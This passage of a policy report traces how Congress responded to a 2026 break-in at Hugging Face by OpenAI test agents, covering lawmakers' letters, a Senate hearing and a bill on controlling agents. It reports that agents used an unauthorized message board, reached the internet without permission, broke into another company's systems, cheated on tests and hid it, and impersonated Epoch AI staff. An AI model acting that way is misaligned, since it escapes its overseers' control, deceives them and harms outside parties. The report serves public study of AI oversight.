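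Hawley's letter used warnings posted on X that week to explain why the matter was urgent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned publicly, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The posts contained no new information about the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Who wrote to OpenAI | General news cited | Trade press and specialists cited | Company material cited |
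|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Ogles and Ramirez | Reuters | WIRED, Business Insider | OpenAI |
| August 3 | 15 state attorneys general | Reuters, BBC | Tom's Hardware | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| August 10 | Casar and 28 others | Reuters, Politico, Axios | A podcast interview | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| September 2 | Casar | None | METR | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog |
| September 9 | Blumenthal | The New York Times, TIME | METR, researchers' site, Hacker News, X | None in the footnotes |
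| September 9 | Hawley | Unknown | METR, researchers' posts on X | OpenAI |

Politico and Axios are hard to place in this table. Anyone can read them, but both cover Washington closely, and people who work there are among their most attentive readers. An Axios story can reach a congressional office early in the morning without reaching many voters.

The shift from news reports to investigations happened because there were no investigations to cite in July. Still, by September the staff of at least three offices were reading METR's findings. Even if newspapers had dropped the story in August, those offices would have had most of the material for their letters.

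### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee, which usually handles disaster management, met on September 30. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research among the witnesses. Apollo, a testing group, had advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. The other witnesses were a law professor, an executive from an industrial security company and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group.

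Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation. OpenAI replied that the invitation had come only the previous Friday, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Lawmakers may have learned more from those meetings than from any document in the table, but there is no public record of what anyone learned.

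Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on their tests and hide it. Kurt Gaudette, the security executive, told senators how an attacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker toward the control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility no longer used its default passwords. Although this case involved misuse by a person rather than AI misbehavior, it shows that a witness can bring a less famous case to senators without a newspaper's help.

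Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents there were, because companies might never report many of them (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Specialists can find unreported incidents only if a company gives them access or an agent leaves traces in public, as on the German website.

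Senators knew about the break-in but disagreed on how to respond. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their agents caused. The day before, he had announced a bill that would make firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, who had heard the same testimony, stressed the need to stay ahead of China. On the eve of the hearing, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had met AI executives, who signed a safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding".

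### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The bill that took its name from the summer's headlines came from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, not from Hawley. They shared it first with Axios, which published *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) on September 3. The sponsors' announcement, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, gives September 9 as the date of introduction.

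Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards and guidelines for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling AI agents on an organization's network. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported that Gottheimer compared this to giving every agent a driver's license. The sponsors had in mind hospitals, utilities and government agencies that might be running unapproved agents, perhaps ones that an employee had switched on or a vendor had built into its software.

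The bill addresses a wider and more ordinary problem than the break-in that gave its sponsors an occasion to introduce it and a title. In July, OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing on purpose. It did not notice for days what they were doing, so better monitoring of its own network would have helped. But the institute's guidelines are normally voluntary, and OpenAI already had security systems that raised alarms.

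### Whether lawmakers wait for the front page

How much the migration claim matters for policy depends on what leads policymakers to act on AI misbehavior. If they learn about it through specialist routes whatever the newspapers print, a move to newsletters and forums would hardly affect them. The move would matter a great deal if they act only after general coverage has made a subject safe to raise.

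The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, the Kill Switch draft, Warner's proposal, Blumenthal's footnotes and the choice of witnesses in September all support the idea that lawmakers do not need a famous episode to act. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Senator Bernie Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16, where a researcher who had investigated the break-in was due to speak.

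Hawley's inquiry into Meta fits the other account, since it followed press reports. His OpenAI investigation may fit it too, because he had been concerned about loss of control for a year but opened the investigation in the week when Coxon's resignation was widely reported. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* tied the decision to an "intense bipartisan backlash" against the most advanced models. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), reported that lawmakers appeared to be responding to the resignation.

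But Hawley can't have been waiting for coverage alone. General outlets had covered the break-in heavily since July 21, and he wrote 50 days later, two weeks after the investigators' reports came out. He also wasn't the first Republican to take up the matter, although The Next Web's account implied he was. Ogles had co-signed the House letter in July, and Moran had co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act. A reasonable guess is that Hawley needed both the evidence and the alarm, which arrived within two weeks of each other.

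Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but a quiet period followed, and the official letters all came after OpenAI's admission on July 21. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have identified the attacker in those five days, so Congress had no company to question. The timing therefore does not clearly show that officials wait for coverage, because the admission brought the headlines and also identified the company to write to.

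Smaller incidents reached Congress alongside the Hugging Face break-in. Casar's August letter to OpenAI also covered two unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute had found in its own tests of agents running the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and a further incident during tests by Irregular, an outside evaluator. His group wrote to Anthropic about that company's lapses on the same day. The members might never have asked about any of these if the break-in had not made the subject prominent, but once it had, their staff easily found the obscure cases.

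This suggests that general news affects which subjects lawmakers take up more than what they can find out. A harder test would be an episode that only specialists had covered. For example, if a lawmaker wrote to a company about the AI agents that impersonated Epoch AI's staff in October 2026 and cited only Epoch AI's account, it would show that an obscure case can prompt official action without being cited alongside a famous one.

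### Reporting by law

In Europe, a regulator can learn of a serious incident without the press or a specialist noticing it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report such incidents to regulators, and The Next Web noted that this requirement covered the break-in. Congress has passed no equivalent. It has not settled what counts as an incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), and the White House's framework also omits a process for public reporting.

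Britain's arrangement differs in that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs tests itself and can see misbehavior as it happens. It made two findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described in a post on August 4. Six days later, 29 members of Congress described the behavior in a letter that cited OpenAI's post and no news report.

A legal duty to report still depends on a company understanding what it has seen. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May 2026 that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission. The team did not understand the implications, and the company resumed the tests in July.
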